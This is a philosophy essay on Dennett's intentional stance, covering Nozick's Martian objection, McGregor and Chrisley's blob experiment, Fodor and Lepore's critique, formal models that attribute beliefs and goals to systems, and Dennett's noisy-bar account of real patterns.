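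The Martian makes the same prediction but needs vastly more information. For example, he has to know that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house, because otherwise it would hit another vehicle, whose course he also had to calculate. As far as he can tell, the Earthling knows none of this, so he can't see how the Earthling knew that the man who got out to buy the bottle would get back into the car.

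Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance. He compares it to the Somerset Maugham story that opens his paper, in which a servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, not knowing that Death already has an appointment with him there that night. Fatalists believe that some events will happen whatever anyone does. Dennett thinks they are wrong but "almost right", because people with beliefs and desires tend to reach the same results despite all sorts of disturbances along the way. For example, Mr Gardner will probably find another shop if the first is shut.

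McGregor and Chrisley object that a rolling rock would puzzle this Martian just as much. An Earthling glances at a rugged slope, sees nothing that could stop the rock, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian reaches the same conclusion by calculating every bounce from the exact shapes of the rock and the slope. The Earthling is right without knowing these details, but that is no reason to attribute beliefs to the rock. The Martian is puzzled only because Dennett has restricted him to calculating forwards from one moment to the next. If we also let him reason from where a thing will end up to where it must pass on the way, he can understand the Earthling's prediction without using the concept of belief.

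This is a good objection to the contest as Dennett describes it. Reaching the same result despite disturbances is not enough for belief, because rocks do it too. But the contest could have tested whether Mr Gardner, unlike the rock, changes what he does in response to what he is told. If his wife had told him that there was already wine in the house, the Earthling would still have predicted the car but not the bottle. If she had told him that the main road was closed, the Earthling would have expected him to take another route. A contest with many such variations would give the Martian something to explain that his experience with rocks had not prepared him for.

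McGregor and Chrisley also complain that Dennett's account is circular. He defines the intentional stance as treating something as having beliefs and desires, and then defines a believer as something that the stance predicts well. These definitions couldn't teach anyone what a belief is unless they already knew. McGregor and Chrisley try to do better with their own physics-only scientist, starting from behaviour that she can describe without psychological concepts.

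### Why the Martians cannot do without beliefs altogether

Dennett points out a "serious flaw" in the contest. The Martian bets and competes against the Earthling, so he already treats him as having beliefs and wanting to win. If the Martian can see this pattern in one Earthling, he should be able to see it in Mr and Mrs Gardner too. Dennett suggests repairing the story by having the Earthling learn Martian and disguise himself as a Martian. The real Martian would then take him for an intelligent being without thinking the same of humans.

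A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford noticed another problem. If the Martian applied his physics to the disguised Earthling, he would predict every X-ray signal the Earthling sent, so the Earthling's prediction would not surprise him. Dennett replies that the Martian would see the prediction appear word by word in his own calculations, as if on a Ouija board, and would wonder how a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence about the car. But the Martian can trace that information. Sound from the kitchen reached the Earthling's ears, and events at the other end of the telephone line led both to Mrs Gardner's words and to the arrival of the car. It is still surprising that so few words were enough, but the Martian could investigate that by calculating what the Earthling would have said after a different call.

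Dennett thinks the real lesson lies in this flaw. We may be able to suppose that the Martians fail to recognise us as intentional systems, but we can't suppose that they lack the concept. If they observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they must view themselves as intentional systems. A Martian can take the physical stance towards himself or his colleagues, but if he takes only that stance, he can't learn from his colleagues what they know. Dennett allows that there might be marvellous, invulnerable things with no use for observing or predicting, but he sees no reason to call them intelligent.

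This only partly undermines the first step of the objection. The Martians cannot do without beliefs altogether, but Nozick's objection requires only that they do without *ours*. Also, the fact that an assumption is unavoidable is not evidence that it is true. A general may have to assume that a bridge is standing in order to plan a retreat, even if he has no idea whether it is.

The argument works better against the objection's conclusion, that whether something is a believer depends on someone seeing it as one. Anyone who sees the Martian as a believer already has a belief, so they must be a believer too, and on this view their status depends on yet another observer. Unless this goes on forever, there must be at least one believer whose status doesn't depend on being seen as one. McGregor and Chrisley face a similar regress, since their scientist is herself an agent with beliefs, and they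 say they are not trying to resolve it.

### Things that physics can leave out

The objection treats "the Martians can do without it" as though it meant "there is no evidence for it". Temperature shows that these are different. A Martian who knew the position and velocity of every atom in a container of helium could predict each atom's path without the concept of temperature. But the helium would still have a temperature, and the Martian would have all the information he needed to work it out. In a gas like helium, the average kinetic energy of the atoms fixes the absolute temperature T:

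average kinetic energy = (3/2) × k × T

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the average is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the temperature is about 300 kelvin, or 27 degrees Celsius. The Martian would get this answer even if he had no use for it.

Probability theory shows where the objection goes wrong. Let M be the complete description of a broker's particles and surroundings, E the broker's behaviour, and H the hypothesis that the broker believes the price will rise. A Martian who knows M is already certain of E, so observing E cannot change how probable he thinks H is:

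P(H | M and E) = P(H | M)

The broker's behaviour gives the Martian no further evidence of belief. But that may be because M already settles whether H is true, and E may still be good evidence for the rest of us, who don't know M. A doctor who has seen the X-ray learns nothing more about a fracture from the patient's limp, but the limp is still evidence for everyone who hasn't seen the X-ray. It would be absurd to conclude that the leg is broken only from their point of view.

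The same point applies to a more general defence of beliefs. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) argues that a theory's power justifies us in accepting the things it relies on, and finds a very similar idea in Dennett's account of the intentional stance. The Martians have a more powerful theory than ours, so they may not be justified in accepting beliefs on this ground, even though we are. But people who know different things are often justified in believing different things, even though the truth is the same for all of them.

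The comparison with temperature doesn't show that people have beliefs. The Martians could also do without caloric, the weightless fluid that many scientists once identified with heat, and caloric doesn't exist. So something they don't need for prediction may or may not be real. Temperature has a better case because physicists agree on how to derive it from the atoms, while there is no agreed method for deriving a broker's beliefs from his particles. An interpretationist would tell the Martian to calculate what the broker would do in a wide range of situations and find the beliefs and desires that best predict it. A representationalist would tell him to look in the broker's brain for states that represent share prices and help cause the selling. Both methods use M, but they might give different answers.

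beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, develops the comparison with temperature in detail. Physicists say that two bodies are in thermal equilibrium when no heat would flow between them if they touched. Two bodies that are each in equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with one another, so we can sort bodies into groups whose members are all at the same temperature, however differently their particles are moving. The share orders form a group in a similar way. On beim Graben's account, the physics of the particles is necessary for a higher-level property like temperature but not sufficient. An observer also has to choose which features of the system matter. But most arbitrary choices lead nowhere, because the system's behaviour must be stable in the right ways for a higher-level property to emerge. This supports Dennett's distinction between the free choice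 of a stance and the objective facts about how well it works.

beim Graben also describes a real case in which the observers are rather like Nozick's Martians. The physicists Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains formed snake-like structures that pumped water out at both ends. When the researchers added a plastic bead, it became the head of a snake, which then swam around picking up loose spheres, growing and speeding up as it went. A writer for *Wired* said that the creature acted hungry, and Aranson joked that it had a very bad temper. Yet according to beim Graben, Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the equations of fluid flow fully account for what the snakes do.

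The snakes show that understanding the physics doesn't stop people from taking the intentional stance, and that the temptation to take it is weak evidence of belief. Flowing water and magnetism account for every sphere that a snake collects, so by Bennett's standard, attributing hunger to it unites nothing further. To avoid calling the snakes true believers, beim Graben treats success from the intentional stance as necessary for belief but not sufficient. A true believer must also remain an intentional system when the conditions of observation change. This requirement would deal with Nozick's cleverer observer, but it revises Dennett's view that reliable prediction is all there is to being a true believer.

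### Mild realism

The pattern that Dennett says the Martians miss is objective but incomplete. People forget things, get tired and hold contradictory beliefs, and the intentional stance may then give no clear account of what they believe. Dennett compares this to drawing a wiring diagram of an audio amplifier that has partly melted. The amplifier is still in some exact physical state, but the terms that described it when it worked no longer fit.

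Suppose a father insists his son is innocent of a burglary but washes the mud off the son's boots before the police arrive. A strong realist would say that the father has a definite belief about his son's innocence, even if his behaviour doesn't reveal what it is. Dennett's milder realism allows that there may be no fact of the matter. The Martian could predict every movement of the father's hands and still be unable to say what he believed, and on Dennett's view the Martian need not have overlooked anything.

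Dennett also accepts that two different sets of attributions might predict a person about equally well, and better than any others. People from two cultures, for example, might attribute different beliefs to the same man because they have different interests. Dennett denies that this makes belief subjective, since how well each set predicts the man is an objective fact, as is any tie between them, and both patterns can be real. In practice he expects such ties to be negligible for anything as complex as a human being.

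On this view, the stance's success is evidence of a pattern in behaviour, but not direct evidence of a matching pattern in the brain. Dennett says we have confirmed the first pattern "beyond skepticism", while the second is a separate hypothesis that he thinks will probably prove correct in some form. He later tried to make the notion of a pattern exact, using noisy patterns of bars.

In his 1993 reply to critics, Dennett said that calling his position "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake. He also regretted having once let a colleague call him an instrumentalist. He preferred to ask his critics whether they were realists about centres of gravity, voices and haircuts, and said he would answer whether he was a realist about beliefs when they could agree about those.

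### Stances and facts

In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of representationalism, and Ernest Lepore challenge Dennett on how taking a stance can have anything to do with what is true if the predictor chooses the stance. They take Dennett's position to be that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't avoid talking about them.

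Fodor and Lepore's paper is a slightly adapted chapter of their book *Holism* (1992), and both make the same argument. Fodor and Lepore argue against Dennett's claim that we must attribute to a creature mostly the beliefs and desires that it ought to have. In the paper, they don't mention Nozick's Martian or distinguish evidential from prudential reasons. The only aliens they discuss come from a passage in which Dennett imagines creatures that have evolved on a distant planet.

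One of Dennett's arguments for this claim appeals to evolution. Natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, so we can assume that an evolved creature's are too. Fodor and Lepore reply that it is a matter of fact whether a creature evolved in this way and whether true beliefs helped it survive. If the argument works, it makes beliefs look more factual. Beliefs also can't have helped anyone survive if, strictly speaking, nobody has any.

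Dennett had also suggested that when biologists say what an organ is for, they are taking the intentional stance towards evolution itself, as though "Mother Nature" had reasons. Fodor and Lepore find it mysterious "how you could make facts out of stances", or how taking a stance could get rid of a fact. They imagine someone saying that the function of a forest is to stop the soil from washing away. We could tell a story in which Father Erosion wants to take the soil and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. The story might help us remember the ecology, or amuse small children, but telling it can't change whether forests have this function. Adding a false story to a true theory doesn't justify any further conclusions.

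This is the nearest Fodor and Lepore come to separating evidence from convenience. The story about Father Erosion has prudential benefits, but those benefits are no reason to believe in him. They think successful prediction can be more than a benefit of this kind, because it can confirm general laws about mental states, just as it confirms laws about anything else.

Fodor and Lepore give the example that the Moon looks larger near the horizon. We can confidently predict that a stranger will have this illusion without assuming that the stranger is rational or knowing what causes the illusion. We can also set a trap for a chess player who always falls for knight forks, and we can expect tomorrow's newspaper because the delivery boy intends to bring it and people reliably do what they intend. Sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States predict a southwest wind in fair summer weather,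 though few of them know why it blows. According to Fodor and Lepore, the assumptions we need for true predictions may differ from those we need for a true theory of the causes.

They also attack the idea that beliefs are, by definition, mostly true. If that is how we define "belief", they say, then perhaps what we have are "shmeliefs", which affect behaviour exactly as beliefs do and would be made true by the same things, but a creature's shmeliefs could conceivably be mostly false. Natural selection might ensure that they were mostly true, and then it would be very hard to tell them from beliefs. A definition can settle what to call our mental states, but it can't show that a state has content only if most of the states related to it are true.

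Although Fodor and Lepore don't discuss the Martian, their claims about stances count against Nozick's conclusion. If neither taking a stance nor refusing to take one can change the facts, then the Martians' lack of interest in our beliefs has no effect on whether we have them. Dennett, their opponent, agrees that it has no effect.

### Dennett's answer to Fodor and Lepore

Dennett replies that the critics who told the story about Father Erosion mistook an explanation for a proof. He talked about Mother Nature to make his view of biology comprehensible, not to establish it. He bases the view on what biologists do. When they say what a wing or an eye is for, they answer a "why" question and defend the answer with reasons that were never anyone's reasons. If such reasons are unacceptable, he says, we can't say that eagles' wings are for flying.

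He thinks their more general mistake was to insist that either beliefs are real in the way they require or there are none. To show why, he applies their argument to a sailboat. A low centre of gravity helps prevent a boat from capsizing, but their argument implies that it can't. A centre of gravity isn't a thing like an atom, so strictly speaking nothing has one, and what a boat doesn't have can't help it stay upright. Since that conclusion is false, something must be wrong with the choice that led to it.

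Comparing beliefs to a sailboat's centre of gravity is an effective reply to the charge that beliefs must be either separate physical items or fictions, but it works less well as a model of belief. A boat's centre of gravity is the average position of its parts, weighted by mass, so everyone who calculates it correctly gets the same point. But Dennett allows that two equally good interpretations of a person may attribute different beliefs. Fodor and Lepore could accept centres of gravity and still ask what fact about the person makes either interpretation true.

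Dennett finds the idea of laws about individual mental states obviously mistaken. Fodor and Lepore had suggested that attributing beliefs would be useful even if people drew a simple logical consequence of what they believed only 87 per cent of the time. Dennett imagines testing this with a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire. Some people mark "p" and "if p then q" as true, but mark "q" as false. We might say they believe the first two sentences and fail to draw the conclusion, but Dennett says their third answer is the best possible evidence that they hadn't understood the first two. We can't establish what someone believes one sentence at a time and then count how often they reason correctly, because we decide what they believe by assuming that they reason correctly.

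Dennett makes a similar point by imagining that someone tries to install the belief that snow is white in a man who knows nothing else about snow. The man might say "snow is white" when asked, but he can't tell snow from bubble gum and has no idea that it falls in winter. Dennett therefore denies that the man believes that snow is white, unless we adopt a new concept of belief. He would consider one only if somebody had evidence that minds really divide into such units. That is a fair demand of anyone who proposes to replace beliefs with shmeliefs, though it doesn't prove that the replacement is impossible.

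Dennett concedes more about the Moon illusion. He agrees that it is regular and reliable, but he regards it as a by-product of the visual system's design, which we can learn about from the design stance. He would explain the chess player's weakness for knight forks similarly, as a bias in how the player searches through possible moves. This saves his theory, but it also means that some of our successful predictions about how things look to people don't depend on treating them as rational.

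### What the Martian shows if each side is right

If Dennett is right, the Martian shows that being a believer doesn't depend on what the observer needs. A person is a believer because the intentional stance would reliably predict that person, even if the observer, like the Martian, never takes that stance. Successful predictions are then direct evidence of belief, since they are samples of the pattern that makes someone a believer. But the evidence can't support anything more definite than the pattern, so in cases like the father's there may be no answer to find.

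If Fodor and Lepore are right, the Martian example shows very little about belief, though it shows something about prediction. On their view, a state of the broker makes it true that the broker expects a price to rise, whichever stance anyone takes. Our predictions can be evidence of that state, but the Martian has better evidence, because his description of the broker's particles covers everything in the broker's head. If he knew what to look for, he could check whether the belief was there. He could also discover that a creature whose behavior we had predicted successfully for years had no beliefs at all. Dennett's view rules this out as long as the predictions would have kept succeeding.

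Nozick's conclusion would be right only if being a believer were nothing more than being convenient to treat as one. An instrumentalist might welcome that, but would then have to say the same about the Martians, and explain how a Martian could find anything convenient without having desires of his own.

Neither Dennett nor Fodor and Lepore can deny that something has beliefs just because a cleverer observer could predict it without attributing any. An engineer who can predict a chess computer's moves from its program alone is like the Martian on a small scale, and the engineer's success doesn't settle whether the computer wants to win. Dennett would decide by asking how well the intentional stance predicts its moves over a wide range of games. Fodor and Lepore would want to know what is going on inside it.

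## The ball and the blob, studied by a scientist with no psychological concepts

Nozick's Martians don't need to attribute beliefs to us because they know where every particle is. McGregor and Chrisley imagine a scientist who also has only physical concepts but, like us, doesn't know how things work inside. An imaginary experiment leads her to something very like beliefs and goals.

They illustrate what the scientist lacks with the Sally–Anne test from developmental psychology. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a box and leave. While Sally is away, a doll called Anne moves the marble to another box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Leslie (1994) reports that by about the age of four, children understand the scene by attributing a false belief to Sally. Younger children tend to point to where the marble is now, though psychologists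 dispute whether this is because they can't imagine false beliefs or because the wording of the question misleads them.

The scientist can't give even a wrong answer, because she doesn't know what "look for" means. Someone would have to ask her which box the Sally object is about to move towards. She would reply that she doesn't know its internal mechanisms and hasn't observed it often enough to say, and she would give the same reply if the dolls were people.

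### Working back from where the blob ends up

The scientist experiments on a blob, one centimetre across, of a kind she has never seen before. A mechanism releases a ball bearing at the top of a rugged slope, at a chosen angle and speed. The ball rolls into one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, and drops towards the floor. A line on the floor separates the left chute's side from the right chute's. Each trial lasts six seconds and starts with the blob at the same spot in front of the slope. The scientist learns only which chute the ball came out of and when, the blob's top speed, and where the blob finished, not the path it took.

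The ball never takes more than five seconds to fall. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the ball's chute within five seconds. The blob never exceeds a certain maximum speed.

The scientist now starts a new trial and wants to predict which side of the line the blob will be on after three seconds. McGregor and Chrisley leave the maximum speed as a symbol, but suppose that it is 2 cm per second and that the line is 5 cm from each chute. If the ball is going to come out on the left, the blob will probably be under the left chute by the fifth second. At three seconds it has only two seconds left, in which it can travel at most 4 cm. It must therefore already be within 4 cm of the left chute, which puts it on the left of the line. At any time t up to five seconds, the same reasoning gives:

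distance from the chute ≤ maximum speed × (5 − t)

After one second the limit is 8 cm, so the blob could still be on the wrong side. After 2.5 seconds it can't be on the wrong side and still arrive on time.

This inference uses a later event to predict an earlier one. The scientist expects the later event because of what happened in previous trials. Mathematicians do something similar when they work out the shape of a curve from its two ends, but we also reason this way from goals. If a colleague always catches the nine o'clock train, we can predict that she will be near the station at ten to nine without knowing which streets she takes.

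The scientist could describe the blob's movement without mentioning where it ends up. The release settings reliably determine which chute the ball comes out of, so she could list the angles and speeds after which the blob goes left. But the slope is so rugged that her list would have no visible pattern, and it would be longer than the rule "the blob ends up under the chute that the ball falls through." If balls released to the left always came out on the left, the list would be as short as the rule, and she would not need to mention the end state.

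McGregor and Chrisley also show that the prediction still holds under some uncertainty. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, 50 use settings that send the ball left 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the wrong chute in 10 of the 100. At worst, all 10 failures fall among the 50 left-hand trials, and in one more of those trials the ball doesn't go left. The blob must therefore travel left in at least 39 of the 50, or 78%. The scientist can calculate this minimum without knowing anything about how the blob works.

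So far the scientist has found something like a goal but nothing like a belief. A force like magnetism might simply be drawing the blob to the ball. Someone who reasoned about Sally this way would fail the test. They would note that Sally usually ends up with her marble in her hand and that the marble is in the second box, and conclude that she will go to the second box.

### A ball that changes course inside a closed box

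McGregor and Chrisley then add that the slope is inside a lead-lined box, which hangs from a few sturdy cables in a vacuum chamber. The front of the box is open when the ball starts to roll. It closes soon afterwards, and the scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside, so that a ball that would have come out of the left chute heads for the right one instead. She again wants to know where the blob will be after three seconds, while the ball is still in the box.

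The rule from the first experiment suggests that the blob will end up on the right-hand side, because it usually ends up where the ball does. But the scientist believes that influences have to travel through space, so nothing can change the blob's movement without first reaching its surface. The lead should block most electromagnetic influences, the vacuum rules out sound, and the cables carry little vibration. (Lead is actually a poor shield against a steady magnetic field, but the argument doesn't depend on the choice of metal.) If the field makes no difference at the blob's surface, the blob will move as it would have without the field. The scientist already knows how to predict that movement. She predicts that the blob will end up on the left-hand side, and in the story it does.

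To predict this failure using only her records of the blob's successes, the scientist had to consider an unreal situation. The ball was actually heading right, but she supposed that nobody had switched on the field and the ball was heading left. She worked out what behaviour would bring the blob under the ball in that situation, and expected the same behaviour in the real one. The unreal situation plays the part of a belief, and ending up under the ball plays the part of a goal. The blob moves as if it wanted to be under the ball and falsely believed that the ball was heading left.

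The unreal situation the scientist chooses has to be the most typical state of affairs compatible with everything that has affected the blob so far. Dennett's rule was that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, by which he means those it would have if it were ideally placed in its environmental niche. The scientist needs only a record of what usually happens, not an opinion about where the blob would ideally be.

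The scientist would pass the Sally–Anne test by the same reasoning, if she had watched Sally find her marble often enough. Anne moved the marble while Sally was out of the room, so the move has had no effect on Sally. Sally will therefore do what would have got her the marble if Anne had left it alone, which is to go to the first box.

### What the blob's behaviour is evidence for

The scientist arrives at belief-like and goal-like posits from measurements, an assumption about how influences travel, and ignorance of the mechanism. She doesn't enjoy thinking of the blob as eager, and she has no habit of seeing minds in things. Her second experiment also tests the posits against a rival explanation, that a force draws the blob towards the ball. Such a force would have pulled the blob to the right, so the blob's move to the left is good evidence against it.

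The blob's move to the left is not evidence against every explanation that leaves out beliefs, because a device that registered how the ball was released and then set off in a fixed direction would also have gone left. McGregor and Chrisley don't claim otherwise, and they deliberately say nothing about what the scientist's reasoning implies about whether the blob itself has beliefs or goals.

Still, the experiment shows that the blob somehow maps the start of the ball's roll to the chute where the ball ends up, despite the rugged slope, because the blob receives no more information about the ball once the box closes. The scientist mentioned the end state because she couldn't see the pattern in the release settings, but the blob responds to that pattern. Its sensitivity doesn't depend on her inability to describe the pattern simply, and a Martian could confirm it particle by particle.

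### How far the argument reaches

McGregor and Chrisley set out conditions that they think are sufficient, though perhaps not necessary, for this kind of explanation. We are justified in positing something like a goal if a system tends to bring about some outcome, and the most practical way to predict its behaviour before then is to reason from both the starting conditions and the outcome. We are justified in positing something like a belief if, in addition, some event could prevent the outcome without affecting the system's behaviour beforehand.

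What is "most practical" again depends on who is predicting, and a scientist who knew the blob's whole mechanism would need neither posit. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett ranks three possible justifications for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. The weakest is that we don't know the mechanism, and he writes that "it would be a sad day for belief and desire" if that were the best we could do. The strongest, which he dismisses, is that chemistry can't explain the behaviour at all. His unity condition falls between the two.

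Bennett's criterion is whether a single mechanism explains the behaviour, even if no one has found that mechanism. If one turned out to control how a chameleon catches flies with its tongue, he expects thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" A single mechanism may also explain the blob's behaviour, because only the angle and speed of a ball vary. If so, the scientist could reason faultlessly and predict correctly even though the blob had no beliefs.

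Some things that nobody would call believers also meet the conditions. Suppose the rolling rock that would puzzle Dennett's Martian always lands in a bucket at the bottom of its slope, and we predict its path from where it will end up. If somebody moves the bucket while the rock is rolling, the rock still goes to where the bucket was. The rock meets the conditions as they stand, so we should say it behaves as if it wanted to be in the bucket and believed the bucket was still there. The blob is a better candidate than the rock because its destination changes when the ball's does, but the conditions don't require this.

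McGregor and Chrisley consider the objection that their scientist is impossible, because nobody could do science without understanding other people as having beliefs. They reply that what matters is her reasoning about the blob, which they say is sound and needs no psychological premises. This seems right, since her calculations use only distances, speeds and influences.

McGregor and Chrisley also compare the scientist with Dennett's Martian in two ways. In one comparison, the Martian corresponds to the scientist when she calculates only forwards, and the Earthling to the scientist when she reasons from end states. Mrs Gardner corresponds to the blob and her husband to the ball, though Dennett's story is more complicated because Mr Gardner has beliefs and the ball doesn't. In the other, we take the Martian's place and try to understand how the scientist can predict the blob. They complain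 that Dennett separates the intentional stance so sharply from the physical stance that he fails to show how beliefs are continuous with physical things.

### Goals and beliefs in mathematical form

McGregor later worked with the mathematical researchers timorl and Nathaniel Virgo on which beliefs and goals we could consistently attribute to a system if we knew how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a theorist imagines an environment for the system, with a success signal that may occur at each step but that the system can't observe. If no other way of behaving would give a better chance of at least one success in that environment, the theorist may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there. The theorist attributes the belief and the goal together, as with the mouse that might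 love or detest cheese.

A system can qualify very easily. In an environment where success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good, so every system does as well as it can. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, also prove that for any deterministic system there is an environment in which *only* its behaviour is best. In this environment, each step brings a 3/4 chance of success as long as all behaviour so far has matched the original system's. After any departure, success never occurs again. The original system is certain to succeed eventually, but a system that departs at the first step fails one time in four, and one that departs at the second fails one time in 16.

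The lectern can therefore again be said to have beliefs, such as the belief that it must stand still or fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the systems that are uniquely best at pursuing some goal are just the deterministic ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect agents by their behaviour, including researchers who compare goals with mechanisms as explanations of that behaviour. McGregor and colleagues doubt that "I must act exactly as I do or fail" would ever be a fruitful explanation of a real agent, but they admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better.

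The blob example suggests part of an answer. The scientist predicted where the blob would be at a time for which she had no measurement, and then what it would do in a situation she had never tried. The theorist, by contrast, chooses the lectern's belief to fit what they already know.

Another result concerns how attributed beliefs change with new information. Suppose a system either succeeds on its first move and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y, and can't tell which has happened. Only action A would bring a second success in X, and only action B would bring a first success in Y. A second success is worth nothing to the system, so it should choose B even if X is 90% likely. We can say that it believes it is in Y, although Y is only 10% likely, or that it thinks it is probably in X but expects no further success there whatever it does. Its behaviour fits both descriptions.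 On the first, the system's belief suits its goal rather than its evidence, so the belief itself rests partly on a prudential reason.

A system with too little memory may not have beliefs that we can treat as updating. For example, a driver might want to leave a motorway at the second exit but be unable to remember whether she has passed the first. If she turns off at each exit with probability p, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2, so her best policy is to toss a coin at every exit. A driver who had updated on passing the first exit would be certain to turn off at the second, but this driver still tosses a coin there.

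### Reading beliefs from inner states

These results concern only outward behaviour, but a related approach starts from a system's inner states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) assigns a set of probabilities to each state. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule gives.

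One of their examples is a machine with two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. It tracks how many more heads than tails have occurred. We can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. If one coin lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them. A lead of three heads then means odds of 8 to 1, assuming the coins started equally likely. But if the coins land heads three times in four and one time in four, each head triples the odds, and the same state of the machine means odds of 27 to 1. The machine's workings fit both interpretations equally well. There doesn't have to be a coin either, because a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely wrong about the world.

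In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if a system can keep things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its real environment that it updates consistently. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. While it is working, only some combinations of switch position and temperature occur. When the switch is on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures that can occur when the switch is on.

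The theorem covers a doorstop too, but a doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, unlike a detective's, which changes with every clue. Virgo and colleagues think the observer chooses the boundary between the system and its environment, the system's goal, and how to interpret the system as pursuing that goal. But like Dennett, they regard the patterns behind an interpretation as real. The number of states a system has also limits how many different beliefs an observer can attribute to it. A thermostat that is only an on–off switch can have at most two beliefs about the room, though McCarthy gave it three.

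## Measuring what an attribution gains in noisy patterns and game-playing agents

An observer who is free to choose any beliefs and goals can find some that fit any deterministic system, even a lectern, so we need a way to tell which attributions gain us anything. Dennett proposed a test based on how much a description shortens the record of what it describes. Researchers have since used related ideas to calculate odds and scores for game-playing programs and language models.

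### Bars hidden in noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, begins with a much simpler case than a believer. He shows six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots, all printed by the same program. In each row, the program alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which makes five black bars. It also gets some dots wrong at random, from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the noisiest. At 50%, no trace of the bars remains, and Dennett tells readers they will have to take his word that the same program made that frame.

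He then supposes that someone wants to send one of the frames to someone else. The sender could report whether each dot is black or white, one dot at a time. This takes 900 bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it works for any frame, with or without a pattern. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if nothing shorter than such a list would reproduce it exactly. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For the cleanest frame, the sender could say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88" and a few others.

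Dennett doesn't work out how long these descriptions would be, but we can estimate it. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so once 90 dots are wrong, listing them separately saves nothing. A better code deals with all the wrong dots together. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong, the best code needs on average:

bits per dot = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits needed to correct them |
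| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

The sender also has to describe the bars, which might take a few dozen bits. By Dennett's test, the bars are real in every frame except F, though E only just passes. A longer strip as noisy as E would pass easily, because the sender would still describe the bars only once.

Dennett argues that calling the frames "A" to "F" and sending a single letter doesn't shorten the description. A general system of names would have to cover every possible frame, and there are so many that the names would be as long as the dot-by-dot list. The same argument applies to attributions that fit any system. The belief "I must act exactly as I do or fail" contains the system's whole list of actions, so it can't be shorter than the list.

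### How far the test depends on the observer

People see the bars at once because human eyes are good at detecting edges. If someone converted frame B into a string of base-16 digits, hardly anyone would notice a pattern, but the short description would still exist. Dennett thinks creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss. So a pattern exists whether or not any observer notices it.

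The observer still has some influence on the test's result. The length of a description depends on the language it is in. Switching between general-purpose programming languages adds at most the length of a program that translates between them, which hardly matters for a long record but could decide a close case like frame E. Observers also choose what to count as noise. A copy-editor wants to remove the misprints from a manuscript, but Dennett put some into a sentence on purpose and wanted the printer to keep them.

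A short description of a system can still be useful when we know all the physics. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and all other cells go off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying this rule. In principle, somebody could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. We could predict its next move by following every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out the best move in the position. The second method might go wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of computation.

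### Brevity against error

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on the bars and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but must calculate much more. Brown says that Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones replies that the simple system allows more bets and makes just as much money. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and that the choice between them may depend on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the bettor can put in.

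Those are prudential reasons for choosing a pattern, but description length provides a different kind of reason. Jones needs about 0.91 bits per dot to correct the errors and Brown about 0.29, so Brown saves about 566 bits over a 900-dot frame. Brown's total description is shorter unless the extra pattern takes more than 566 bits to state. If the series continues, the saving grows while the number of bits needed to state the pattern stays the same. Once the saving exceeds that number, the evidence would show that Brown had found something Jones had missed, even if Jones had good reason not to bother with it.

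But more data might not settle every dispute. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones disagrees. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Suppose that each of them is right in some of these disagreements and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett says that no deeper fact would make one of them right about what Ella believed and wanted. This is hard to accept about a suicide, but a short description of her behaviour does not help us avoid it.

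We can't tell from a pattern alone what produced it, either. Dennett made another set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around five positions. He then repeatedly picked three adjacent dots and gave all three the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp bars, though nothing in the process specified where their edges should be. Someone who saw only the result might well describe it as clean bars with noise added. Dennett thinks the pattern of a person's beliefs could arise in a similar way.

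Dennett thinks betting separates real patterns from popular ones. Astrologers find a detailed system of patterns in events, but he remarks that while people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has by betting on them.

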